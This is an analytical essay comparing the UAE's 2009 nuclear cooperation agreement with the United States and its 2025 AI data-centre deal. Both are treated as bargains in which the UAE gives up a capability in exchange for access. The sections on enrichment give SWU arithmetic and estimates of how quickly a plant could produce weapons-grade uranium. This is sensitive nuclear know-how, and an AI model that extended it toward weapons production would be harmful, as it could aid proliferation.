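# The UAE's nuclear agreement and AI campus deals with the United States as exchanges of capability for access

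## The two agreements and what they exchange

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made two agreements with the United States on technologies subject to US export controls. The first, from 2009, covers civil nuclear power. The UAE committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel, and it relied on foreign suppliers for its reactors and their fuel. The second, from May 2025, covers artificial intelligence. The UAE accepted American security conditions, and the United States backed a planned 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that will run on American chips.

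Emirati officials treat the second agreement as a continuation of the first. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, called the safeguards on AI chips "nothing new" and pointed to the strict safeguards on the nuclear programme. The comparison is fair on safeguards, but Al Otaiba left out the renunciation that made the 2009 agreement unusual, and it is far from clear that the AI deal contains anything like it.

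### Giving up a capability for access

In a capability-for-access bargain, a state gives up, or agrees not to build, a national capability and in return receives what that capability would have provided. The preamble to the U.S. Government's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) contains both halves of such a bargain. The UAE affirms that it will renounce domestic enrichment and reprocessing in favour of long-term supply from abroad, and the United States affirms its intent to support international fuel markets so that the supply is reliable.

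Ordinary trade does not require the buyer to give up a capability. A country that buys airliners remains free to build its own. Alliances are promises of support, usually military. Allies sometimes go without a weapon because a partner has it, but most alliance commitments do not require a country to give up an industry. Sanctions differ from these agreements because one state imposes them on another without its consent.

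Export controls are hard to classify as exchanges of capability for access. When the United States relaxes a restriction for a buyer that meets its conditions, the buyer can meet them by spending money or breaking off relations with a third country, and still keep every capability it had. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a deal close to this, in which the UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, and got access to Nvidia chips and other US technology in return. These are real concessions, but whether they amount to forgoing a capability depends on what the UAE could otherwise have built, and with whose help.

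The nuclear version of the bargain was American policy well before the UAE took it up. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009), the United States and others had argued for several years that only a few countries should have enrichment plants, and that the rest should get assurances of fuel supply to encourage them not to build any. The buyer gives up enrichment at once, while the seller delivers over decades, so the buyer risks the seller changing its mind. The seller also takes a risk, since a buyer can accept the reactors, train its engineers on them and then start enriching anyway.

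### From uranium ore to reactor fuel, or to a bomb

Uranium is mined as ore. A mill turns the ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when heated. Enrichment then raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily in a reactor. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The gas passes through a series of spinning centrifuges, each of which separates the two isotopes a little further, until the share of uranium-235 reaches the 3 to 5 per cent that most power reactors need. A fabrication plant then presses the enriched uranium into pellets and loads them into fuel rods.

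After several years in the reactor, the rods come out as spent fuel, which is hot and intensely radioactive. Roughly 1 per cent of it is plutonium, formed when some of the uranium-238 absorbed neutrons. The operator can store the spent fuel indefinitely, or a reprocessing plant can dissolve it and chemically separate the plutonium and leftover uranium, which can go into new fuel.

Enrichment and reprocessing can also produce material for weapons. A bomb needs either separated plutonium or uranium enriched to around 90 per cent, and centrifuges that enrich uranium to 5 per cent can also enrich it to 90. Most of the work of reaching 90 per cent is done by the time the uranium is suitable for reactor fuel. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a plant must remove 825 of the other atoms, leaving 7 in 175. To reach 90 per cent from there, it must remove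 only about 167 more. This count ignores losses and is only a rough guide to the work the centrifuges do. The 2009 agreement sets the line between low and high enriched uranium at 20 per cent.

Reprocessing is dangerous for a different reason. It separates plutonium from the highly radioactive material in spent fuel. Until then, the plutonium is very hard to steal or use, because the radiation would kill anyone who handled the fuel without shielding.

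A state that buys finished fuel and never separates plutonium therefore gets the electricity without either route to a bomb. It also avoids the large expense of enrichment and reprocessing, but it loses control over its own fuel. Condoleezza Rice, then US Secretary of State, described the two processes as "expensive and proliferation-sensitive" when she signed the first version of the UAE agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE*.

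### What the treaty leaves open and what US law requires

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks its nuclear material and facilities. Writing about Saudi Arabia, the Arms Control Association (2026) notes that a non-nuclear-weapon state may legally enrich uranium, but only under these safeguards. The UAE also had this option under the NPT and gave it up in 2009.

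A promise not to enrich is worth more if inspectors can detect a hidden plant, but ordinary safeguards are weak on this point because they let inspectors visit only sites where nuclear material is present. After the discovery of secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s, the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state adopts separately. It opens places such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines to inspection, and allows short-notice visits and environmental sampling over wide areas. The NPT does not require states to adopt it, according to the Arms Control Association.

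Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately requires the United States to conclude a cooperation agreement with a country before American firms can export reactors, major reactor parts or reactor fuel to it. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), a primer for the US Congress, lists the nine conditions that such a "123 agreement" must normally meet. The partner may not use anything it receives for explosives or for any other military purpose. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand back what it supplied. The partner must also get American approval before it enriches or reprocesses material that falls under the agreement.

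That last condition gives Washington a say over US-supplied uranium and over material produced in US-supplied reactors, but it does not stop the partner from enriching uranium from elsewhere in its own plant. The "gold standard", as people in the field call it, is a commitment to renounce enrichment and reprocessing altogether and adopt the Additional Protocol. This goes well beyond the Act, which, as Kerr and Nikitin note, does not require partners to forgo either technology.

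A 123 agreement authorises nuclear trade but does not guarantee it. Each export of nuclear material, equipment or technology still needs a specific licence or other authorisation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US nuclear regulator, issues the export licences. Before a standard agreement can take effect, Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it. The agreement may then take effect unless a joint resolution of disapproval has become law.

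### AI chips and the export licence

Advanced AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers need them to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit vast amounts of data, and to run the finished model each time somebody uses it. A leading model needs tens of thousands of chips or more, wired together in one place. The industry measures these sites by the electricity they draw, and one gigawatt is about what a large nuclear reactor produces. The plans for the Abu Dhabi campus include nuclear power alongside solar and gas, which links the two Emirati programmes.

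The number of chips a company owns limits what it can build. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that Saudi or Emirati companies that amassed the equivalent of more than about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips over two years would be on track to build data centres of the size used at the frontier of AI development. American officials have worried about the US lead in AI and about diversion, in which chips sold to one country end up in another. China is the main concern. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported that the UAE's links with China had limited its access to American chips under President Biden.

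The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, regulates these exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. When a chip needs a licence, the seller must get BIS's permission to ship it to a particular recipient and end user. BIS can approve the application, attach conditions or refuse it. It can also change how readily it approves applications without changing the licence requirement, as it did for certain semiconductors in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

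US export rules also cover re-export to a third country and transfer between holders within the same country, so a chip in an Abu Dhabi data centre remains subject to US law after the buyer has paid for it. The licence requirement for the most capable chips formally applies worldwide, but BIS enforces it only for certain destinations and for companies with headquarters or parents in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The UAE is still one of those destinations, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), although since July 2026 its government agencies and a list of approved companies can receive the chips without a licence.

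Nuclear buyers can appeal to rights under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. No comparable treaty covers AI chips, so the UAE's access to them depends only on American regulation and whatever the two governments agree.

### The governments and the companies

On the Emirati side, state and company are hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that is building the campus. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president, and chair of the government council on AI. Core42 is G42's cloud and infrastructure subsidiary. G42 had close American ties before 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes Microsoft as G42's biggest customer and a $1.5 billion investor with a board seat. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reported that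 G42 hoped to build 10 to 100 times the data centre capacity in its agreement with Microsoft.

The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), the announcement on the UAE president's website, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco supplies the networking and security equipment, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

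Because of this division of labour, "access" means something different in each agreement. Electricity from an Emirati reactor goes to the Emirati grid, but the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025); hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies. Emirati users can buy services from those firms, but hosting the chips does not by itself let the UAE decide how they are used.

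### The two agreements in outline

The UAE cabinet approved a nuclear policy on 23 March 2008. The government expected electricity demand to rise from 15.5 gigawatts that year to more than 40 in 2020, and thought natural gas could meet only half of this, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand*. The same policy, as quoted in Emirates 24/7's *Nuclear white paper released*, renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE thus renounced both as its own policy a year before doing so became an obligation to the United States.

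Rice and the Emirati foreign minister signed a first version of the agreement on 15 January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, which never sent it to Congress. The Obama administration signed a revised version on 21 May 2009 and submitted it to Congress the same day. Al Otaiba, who defended the AI deal sixteen years later, signed for the UAE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the congressional review period ended on 17 October, the UAE cabinet approved the agreement on 26 October, and it entered into force on 17 December 2009. Its term is 30 years.

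The AI deal moved faster than the nuclear agreement. President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The text of the framework behind it, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", is dated 16 May on the Emirati foreign ministry's website, though the American announcement of the campus had already named the framework. The companies launched Stargate UAE on 22 May and expected its first 200 megawatts in 2026.

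The nuclear agreement has defined terms and numbered articles, and Congress reviewed it. The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), as published by the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is only four paragraphs long. It mentions "a set of joint commitments" without listing them and provides for a working group within 30 days. It does not specify a number of chips or a duration, and it has no withdrawal clause. More specific terms come from other sources. The White House announced that the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The widely repeated figure of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year came from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, as KSL reported.

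The nuclear agreement is a detailed legal text, while the AI campus deal is documented in a short public statement, regulations and press reports. The same questions apply to both. What did the UAE give up, and could it otherwise have had it? Did the United States promise a guarantee, an effort, or only permission to apply for a licence in return? Did it later offer a rival better terms? How much has been delivered, in reactors and fuel under the nuclear agreement and in chips and working megawatts under the AI deal, and who can take it back?

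## What the UAE renounced in 2009

A state renounces a capability when it accepts an obligation to another party not to have that capability at all. Governments often promise less. A policy statement describes a government's intentions, which it can drop without breaking any agreement. A moratorium pauses work until a certain date or event. An ordinary 123 agreement gives the United States consent rights but leaves the partner free to enrich uranium from elsewhere.

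By the end of 2009 the UAE had gone further than any of these, in steps that began with its 2008 policy.

### From a policy paper to Article 7

The UAE published its nuclear policy on 20 April 2008, four weeks after the cabinet approved it. The government hoped for long-term fuel supply and for fuel leasing, in which a supplier takes back the spent fuel, World Nuclear News reported. On 21 April, the UAE and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in Bahrain that repeated the commitment. The memorandum was not legally binding, the Congressional Research Service noted.

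The Arms Control Association reports that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia made similar preliminary pledges that year. The Saudi pledge did not last. On 22 July 2026 the US Energy Secretary signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia that leaves out the gold standard, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

The version that Rice signed in January 2009 referred to the Emirati policy in its preamble. Under its terms, cooperation would end if the UAE broke its pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., UAE Sign Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. But the pledge itself was still a policy, and the UAE Embassy's *The United Arab Emirates and the United States Sign Bilateral Agreement* (2009) listed it among the country's "policy commitments". Ambassador Al Otaiba had already called the agreement "the gold standard" in December 2008, before the article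 that now defines the term existed.

Critics in Congress and elsewhere objected that a pledge in a preamble might not bind the UAE. A preamble states an agreement's aims and helps lawyers interpret its articles, but it does not usually create obligations. After Obama took office, the two governments reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE. Hillary Clinton, then Secretary of State, and Steven Chu, then Energy Secretary, explained the change in a memorandum of 20 April 2009, which appears with the agreement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009).

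Article 7 of the agreement contains that ban. Obama (2009) wrote in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Proposed Agreement for Cooperation* that the article would turn Emirati policy into "a legally binding obligation from the UAE to the United States". No other partner had accepted such an obligation in a US nuclear cooperation agreement.

### What Article 7 covers

Under Article 7 the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities within its territory". The agreement defines these as plants for enrichment, reprocessing, making heavy water or making fuel that contains plutonium. Heavy water is on the list because it lets a reactor run on natural uranium, so a state can use it to produce plutonium without enriching uranium. The UAE also may not carry out activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, a phrase broad enough to cover research as well as production.

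Article 7 goes further than Article 6, which contains the consent rights usual in such agreements. If the UAE bought natural uranium from Kazakhstan and centrifuges from a supplier with no American connection, Washington would have no say under Article 6 alone, because neither the uranium nor the equipment came from the United States. Under Article 7, the UAE would be in breach as soon as it possessed the enrichment plant, even if it had not enriched any uranium.

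The ban applies only inside the UAE, so an Emirati company could buy a share in an enrichment plant abroad. It does not cover uranium mining, conversion to hexafluoride or the manufacture of ordinary uranium fuel, and Article 2 includes the search for uranium mining resources among the areas of cooperation. In its stricter 2008 policy, the UAE had ruled out all fuel-cycle work except the management and disposal of waste, but only part of that policy became an obligation.

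An Emirati enrichment plant would require an amendment to the agreement, not just American consent. The Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the articles, mentions American rights to consent to activities under Articles 5, 6 and 7. But the only activity that Article 7 leaves open to such consent is the examination of irradiated material. The annex also requires any enrichment or reprocessing that the two governments approve for material under the agreement to take place outside the UAE.

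Article 7 sets no date after which the UAE may enrich uranium. It continues to apply after the agreement's 30-year term for as long as nuclear items subject to the agreement remain in the country.

Article 12 preserves both countries' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, in wording that follows the NPT. The more sensible reading is that the UAE kept this right but promised not to use it to enrich on its own territory. A literal reading might cancel Article 7, since many governments consider enrichment part of the right. Keeping the right let the UAE renounce enrichment without conceding that the NPT denies it to anyone, which would have been awkward while its neighbours were defending the same right.

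Article 4 limits how much enriched uranium the United States may transfer to the amount the two governments agree the reactors need. In setting that amount, they must consider the "supply constraints" that follow from the UAE's renunciation. The UAE can therefore argue for a larger fuel reserve than a country with its own enrichment plant would need. The United States also promised to "endeavor" to keep fuel supplies reliable, which is weaker than a guarantee.

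### Inspections and American remedies

The UAE had to accept closer inspection before it could receive US nuclear exports. In 2009 it had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but also a Small Quantities Protocol, which suspends most detailed inspection rules for states with almost no nuclear material. Under the Agreed Minute, the United States could not license nuclear exports to the UAE until it had ended that exemption and brought the Additional Protocol into force. This condition was also a first for a US agreement. The UAE signed the Additional Protocol in April 2009 and brought it into force in December 2010.

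Under Article 13, if the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and any plutonium or enriched uranium produced with it, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice. It has the same rights if the UAE breaks its safeguards agreement or explodes a nuclear device. Before acting on a violation, the United States must consider whether it was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so. The United States must also pay fair market value for anything it takes back.

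These remedies apply only to American supplies. The UAE owes its obligation not to enrich to the United States alone, so if it began to enrich, the agreement would not require France or anyone else to stop selling to it. The Arms Control Association reported critics' complaint that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France. The complaint is partly right, but the ban covers every enrichment plant on Emirati soil, whoever builds it. The right of return is also much weaker in practice than in the text. The United States could ship fresh fuel home, but nobody is going to dismantle an operating reactor to send back the American parts.

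Even without a violation, the United States also has the right to insist that plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement leave the UAE if it considers that "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint" require it. The material would go to the United States or to a third country that both governments accept. American officials took the idea from the 1981 agreement with Egypt. The right was presumably meant for emergencies such as a war or a change of government.

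The removal right, like the consent rights, covers only material with an American link. If American uranium makes up a quarter of the fuel in a reactor from another country, the United States can claim a quarter of the plutonium the fuel produces. Article 7 applies regardless of how much of the material is American.

### Sending spent fuel to Europe

Giving up reprocessing left the UAE with fewer ways to deal with its spent fuel. The UAE asked for help, and in the Agreed Minute the United States approved in advance any shipment of spent fuel to France or the United Kingdom for storage or reprocessing. The UAE must notify the United States of each shipment and confirm beforehand that the material will stay within Euratom, the European nuclear community, under US-Euratom rules. It cannot take back the recovered plutonium or uranium without further US agreement.

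Few countries had received such approval. The Congressional Research Service listed Japan, Switzerland and Norway, as well as Finland and Sweden, whose agreements have since lapsed. Japan and Switzerland could bring their plutonium home for use in power reactors, while the UAE got the same stricter terms as Norway. The State Department also saw an advantage for the United States, since regular shipments would move spent fuel out of the Middle East to countries with more experience guarding it.

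The British half of this concession has since lost its value. Britain left Euratom in 2020, so a shipment there could no longer meet the condition as written, and it closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022. France remains an option if French law and policy allow the shipment.

### The ban in Emirati law

The UAE had also promised to put the renunciation into its own law, and did so before the agreement took effect. The president signed the law on 4 October 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *UAE adopts nuclear law*. Article 2 of the law, *A Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009*, prohibits designing, building, developing or operating enrichment or reprocessing facilities anywhere in the country, including its free zones. The law defines enrichment as any process meant to raise the share of uranium-235 above its natural level of 0.72 per cent, so the ban covers enrichment plants of any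 size, whether for reactor fuel or weapons.

Anyone who intentionally breaks the law faces up to a year in prison, a fine of between 500,000 and 50 million dirhams (about $14 million), or both. These penalties might deter a company or an official acting alone, but they would not stop the government, which could change the law.

The domestic ban is also narrower than Article 7, because it does not mention heavy water or plutonium fuel. It is useful mainly as evidence of intent and as an obstacle within the state, because a ministry that wanted an enrichment programme would first have to get the law changed in public.

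### How much enrichment the reactors need

The UAE went on to build four reactors of about 1.4 gigawatts each. To fuel them itself, it would have needed a plant large enough to enrich the uranium they use. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The number of units required depends on how much uranium goes in and how far the plant separates uranium-235 from uranium-238.

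Take 1 kilogram of fuel at 4.5 per cent uranium-235. The plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711 per cent and leaves behind depleted uranium, known as tails, at 0.25 per cent. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in either the fuel or the tails, which fixes the amount of natural uranium:

(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg

Of this, 1 kg becomes fuel and 8.22 kg becomes tails. The next step uses a value function, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. It comes to 2.78 for the fuel, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in:

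(1 × 2.78) + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) = 6.9 SWU

A 1.4-gigawatt reactor produces about 4 gigawatts of heat. If it runs 90 per cent of the time and gets 50 gigawatt-days of heat from each tonne of uranium, it uses about 26 tonnes of fuel a year. Four reactors use about 105 tonnes a year, which takes roughly 720,000 SWU to enrich. Other plausible assumptions about how long the fuel lasts give roughly 650,000 to 800,000 SWU.

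Commercial enrichment plants are much larger than the UAE's reactors would require. The plant that the European company Urenco runs in New Mexico can do between 4 and 5 million SWU a year, and Orano's Georges Besse II plant in France about 7.5 million, enough for some 40 reactors the size of the UAE's. The whole Emirati fleet would use about a tenth of the French plant's capacity. A domestic plant built only for these reactors would therefore have had to spread its fixed costs over far less fuel. It also would not have made the UAE independent, because the country would still have had to import natural uranium or find its own, and to pay for conversion and fuel fabrication abroad unless it built those plants too.

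The IAEA estimates that a state might be able to make a bomb with roughly 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 28 kg of uranium.

| | Natural uranium needed | Separative work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of reactor fuel at 4.5% | 9.2 kg | 6.9 SWU |
| Fuel for four reactors for a year | about 970 tonnes | about 720,000 SWU |
| 28 kg of uranium at 90% | about 5.4 tonnes | about 5,800 SWU |

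An enrichment plant large enough to fuel the Emirati reactors could enrich enough uranium for one bomb in about three days, if its operators rearranged the centrifuges and nobody stopped them. Even a plant with one hundredth of that capacity, too small to be useful as a fuel supplier, could make enough material for a bomb every ten months.

Reprocessing has a similar imbalance. Four reactors discharge about 105 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly a tonne of plutonium. The IAEA's equivalent threshold for plutonium is 8 kg. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use in a weapon than plutonium made for the purpose, but a state that reprocessed all this fuel would separate about 125 times the threshold amount each year.

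### What the option was worth

In 2009 the UAE had almost no nuclear capability to give up. The State Department's assessment, in the U.S. House of Representatives document, found "virtually no indigenous science and technology base in the nuclear area" and no fuel cycle. The agreement also rules out U.S. transfers of enrichment technology, so to enrich uranium the UAE would have had to find another supplier willing to sell it centrifuges or spend many years developing its own. Foreign companies already sold enrichment as a service.

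Hamad Al Kaabi, the UAE's representative to the IAEA, made this case himself in The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*, arguing that the "mature and diverse" fuel market gave his country enough security without domestic enrichment. Ellen Tauscher (2009), in *US - UAE Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, her testimony to Congress as an under secretary of state, held up the UAE as an example of a country that had concluded it did not need its own fuel cycle. The Carnegie Endowment noted in September 2026 that most countries find it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. On this account, the UAE had no plans to develop the capability it traded away.

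Besides gaining access to reactors, the UAE could show Congress its good intentions by renouncing enrichment, while giving up little. Congress did not trust the UAE in 2009. The smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had used the country as a hub, and American officials accused firms based there of helping Iran buy military and nuclear-related goods. Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill to block the agreement unless the UAE tightened its export controls and cracked down on illicit trade. Congress let the review period pass without blocking the agreement, though nobody can know what would have happened without Article 7. The UAE still benefits from the reputation it gained, and the UAE Embassy's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* page still advertises the agreement as the gold standard.

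This account is incomplete because it treats enrichment only as a way to make fuel. Saudi Arabia had no power reactors and even less commercial need than the UAE for an enrichment plant, yet it refused for years to give up the option. Gilinsky and Sokolski (2019), in *The Nonproliferation Gold Standard*, blamed this refusal for much of the delay in Saudi talks with Washington and stressed that enrichment offers a route to nuclear weapons. The Saudis eventually got an agreement that leaves them "a viable pathway to uranium enrichment", according to *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Middle East Institute, NUS). A government that delays its own reactors to keep an option with no commercial use must value that option for some other reason, whether as a hedge against Iran, as a bargaining chip or for prestige.

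The option to enrich can also become more valuable over time. In 2009 the UAE had no reactors and few nuclear engineers, but it planned from the start to train its own people, and each year of operating reactors makes an enrichment programme slightly more plausible. Article 7's restriction stays the same as the country becomes more capable.

But an enrichment plant can also make its owner less safe. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's plants, and the Carnegie Endowment lists the danger of Iranian retaliation among the reasons for Saudi Arabia to hesitate. A country that openly renounces enrichment avoids much suspicion, and perhaps an attack.

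The commercial argument is nevertheless convincing for electricity, and the figures for the four reactors support it. The UAE gave up a hedge, a legal option that would have taken years and foreign help to use and was worth more if a neighbour kept the same option open. Its negotiators may well have seen this. The agreement's equal-treatment clause lets the UAE ask for talks on new terms if the United States offers a better deal elsewhere in the region. A country that considered enrichment worthless would have had less reason to want that clause, but this is only weak evidence of what the negotiators thought, because the clause follows the one in Egypt's agreement.

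## What the UAE was promised and received for its reactors

A country that renounces enrichment needs others to enrich its uranium for as long as its reactors run. "Assured supply" usually means an arrangement meant to make that service reliable, and some arrangements are much stronger than others.

The weakest assurance of fuel supply is a government's promise to try, which it can keep even if no fuel arrives. A commercial contract is firmer because the buyer can sue a company that does not deliver, but the company still needs an export licence, and the contract may excuse it if its government refuses one. A stockpile of fuel protects the buyer until it runs out, whatever suppliers and governments decide. A legal guarantee would require a government to deliver the fuel itself or find another supplier, even after a quarrel with the buyer. Governments are reluctant to give such guarantees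 because they want to be able to cut off a customer that starts to worry them.

The United States gave the UAE a promise of effort. The UAE arranged the contracts itself, and put some money towards an international stock.

### The American promise

In Article 4(5) of the 2009 agreement (U.S. Government text), the United States promised that it "shall endeavor to take such actions as are necessary and feasible" to ensure a reliable fuel supply, including timely exports. Washington must try, but only by feasible means, and the agreement names nobody else to judge what is feasible.

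The agreement also gives the UAE little recourse if the United States does not try to maintain the fuel supply. The remedies in Article 13 do not cover a violation of Article 4. If American fuel exports stopped, the UAE could request consultations and negotiate but could not force arbitration, and Article 7 would still forbid it to enrich uranium. The UAE might have a better argument under general treaty law, which allows a state to respond to a serious breach, but it would first have to show that a failure to "endeavor" was a serious breach.

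The promise also expires before the renunciation does. Article 4(5) applies "during the period of this Agreement", which ends in December 2039 unless the two governments extend it, and Article 4 is not among the articles that continue afterwards. The Korean builders expected to help run the reactors for 60 years, so most of the plant's life falls after 2039.

India's own agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2008, gave it more specific assurances of fuel supply than the UAE got. The UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing, while India kept its plants for both and has never joined the NPT. The United States undertook to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if supplies failed, to join India in convening friendly supplier countries to restore them. President Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding, so India, like the UAE, did not get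 a guarantee.

The UAE therefore relied mainly on the market for assurance of its fuel supply. As a backstop, it pledged $10 million in August 2008 towards an international fuel bank that the IAEA would run, the Congressional Research Service reported. The bank opened in Kazakhstan and has held about 90 tonnes of low enriched uranium since 2019. That is less than the four Emirati reactors use in a year, and other countries may also need it. A factory would still have to turn the uranium into fuel assemblies.

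### Four reactors from South Korea

The Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), a state company, chose its builder in December 2009, the month the agreement entered into force. It had shortlisted the French company Areva, which offered its EPR reactor; GE Hitachi, with its ABWR; and a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), with the APR1400. KEPCO won with a price of about $20.4 billion for four units, much of it fixed, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*.

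Access in the nuclear agreement meant permission to buy, and the UAE paid for most of the project itself. By 2016 the financing had reached $24.4 billion, of which Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance was to lend up to $16.2 billion. The Export-Import Bank of Korea lent $2.5 billion.

The reactors stand at Barakah, on the Gulf coast west of Abu Dhabi city. KEPCO's consortium poured the first concrete in July 2012.

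| Unit | Planned start | Connected to the grid | Commercial operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2017 | August 2020 | April 2021 |
| 2 | 2018 | September 2021 | March 2022 |
| 3 | 2019 | October 2022 | February 2023 |
| 4 | 2020 | March 2024 | September 2024 |

Each unit was about four years late. The builders finished Unit 1 in March 2018, but the Emirati nuclear regulator then made more than 400 adverse findings about the operating company's readiness to run it. One underlying problem was that Arabic and Korean speakers had to work together in English. Nothing in this account suggests that a supplier withheld anything.

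The plant has run well since. In the year to September 2025, its first with all four units operating, it produced 40 terawatt-hours and met 25 per cent of the UAE's electricity needs, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Barakah Nuclear Energy Plant completes first year of full fleet operations*. That output is about 85 per cent of what the reactors would produce if they ran at full power all year. The National's *UAE's nuclear contribution to electricity, from zero to 23%* (2025) put the share at 22.9 per cent for 2024, when Unit 4 ran for only part of the year.

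### American technology in a Korean design

Washington had a say in this sale although the seller was Korean. The APR1400 was based on an American design, the System 80+, and Westinghouse, the American company behind it, was part of KEPCO's consortium. In 2012 the US Export-Import Bank approved $2 billion in financing for American parts and services, mostly coolant pumps and controls. Coolant pumps, which push water through the reactor core, are among the major parts whose export requires a 123 agreement.

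US rules also cover American nuclear know-how in foreign designs, so a company may need authorisation from the US Energy Department to pass it on to another country. Westinghouse relied on these rules in 2022, when it sued in Washington to stop Korean sales of the same design in Poland and the Czech Republic. A judge dismissed the case the following year because only the US government can enforce the rules. If there had been no 123 agreement in 2009, the United States could have blocked the Korean project or forced KEPCO to redesign it without American parts.

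The UAE also depends on Korea for personnel. In 2017 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a KEPCO subsidiary, agreed to provide 400 qualified staff to support the operating company until 2030. Experienced operators take much longer to replace than uranium, which a country can stockpile.

### The fuel contracts

ENEC began looking for fuel in July 2011, six years before it expected to need any, and signed with six suppliers a year later. The contracts covered the first 15 years of operation, and ENEC valued them at about $3 billion (*Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation Awards Nuclear Fuel Supply Contracts*, ENEC, 2012).

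| Supplier | Based in | Contracted to provide |
|---|---|---|
| ConverDyn | United States | Conversion |
| Uranium One | Canada | Natural uranium |
| Rio Tinto | United Kingdom | Natural uranium |
| Urenco | United Kingdom | Enrichment |
| Areva (now Orano) | France | Natural uranium, conversion, enrichment |
| Tenex | Russia | Natural uranium, conversion, enrichment |

ENEC expected this uranium to generate 450 million megawatt-hours, which works out at about $6.70 per megawatt-hour, excluding the cost of making the fuel assemblies. At that price ENEC could afford to pay extra for a secure supply, and it did so by spreading its purchases so that three companies could convert its uranium and three could enrich it.

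None of the enrichers was American. The only American supplier, ConverDyn, provided conversion, which Areva and Tenex also offered. If the United States had refused exports in those years, the plant would have lost a supplier it could replace.

Russia was a much larger supplier. The World Nuclear Association reports that Tenex, part of the Russian state nuclear group Rosatom, claimed to have won half the supply. The claim is plausible, because Areva valued its own contract at about $500 million, a sixth of the total. The Russian share may have been even higher, since Rosatom already controlled Uranium One, the Canadian supplier, through a subsidiary. A policy that the UAE adopted partly to reassure the United States therefore left its reactors heavily dependent on Russia.

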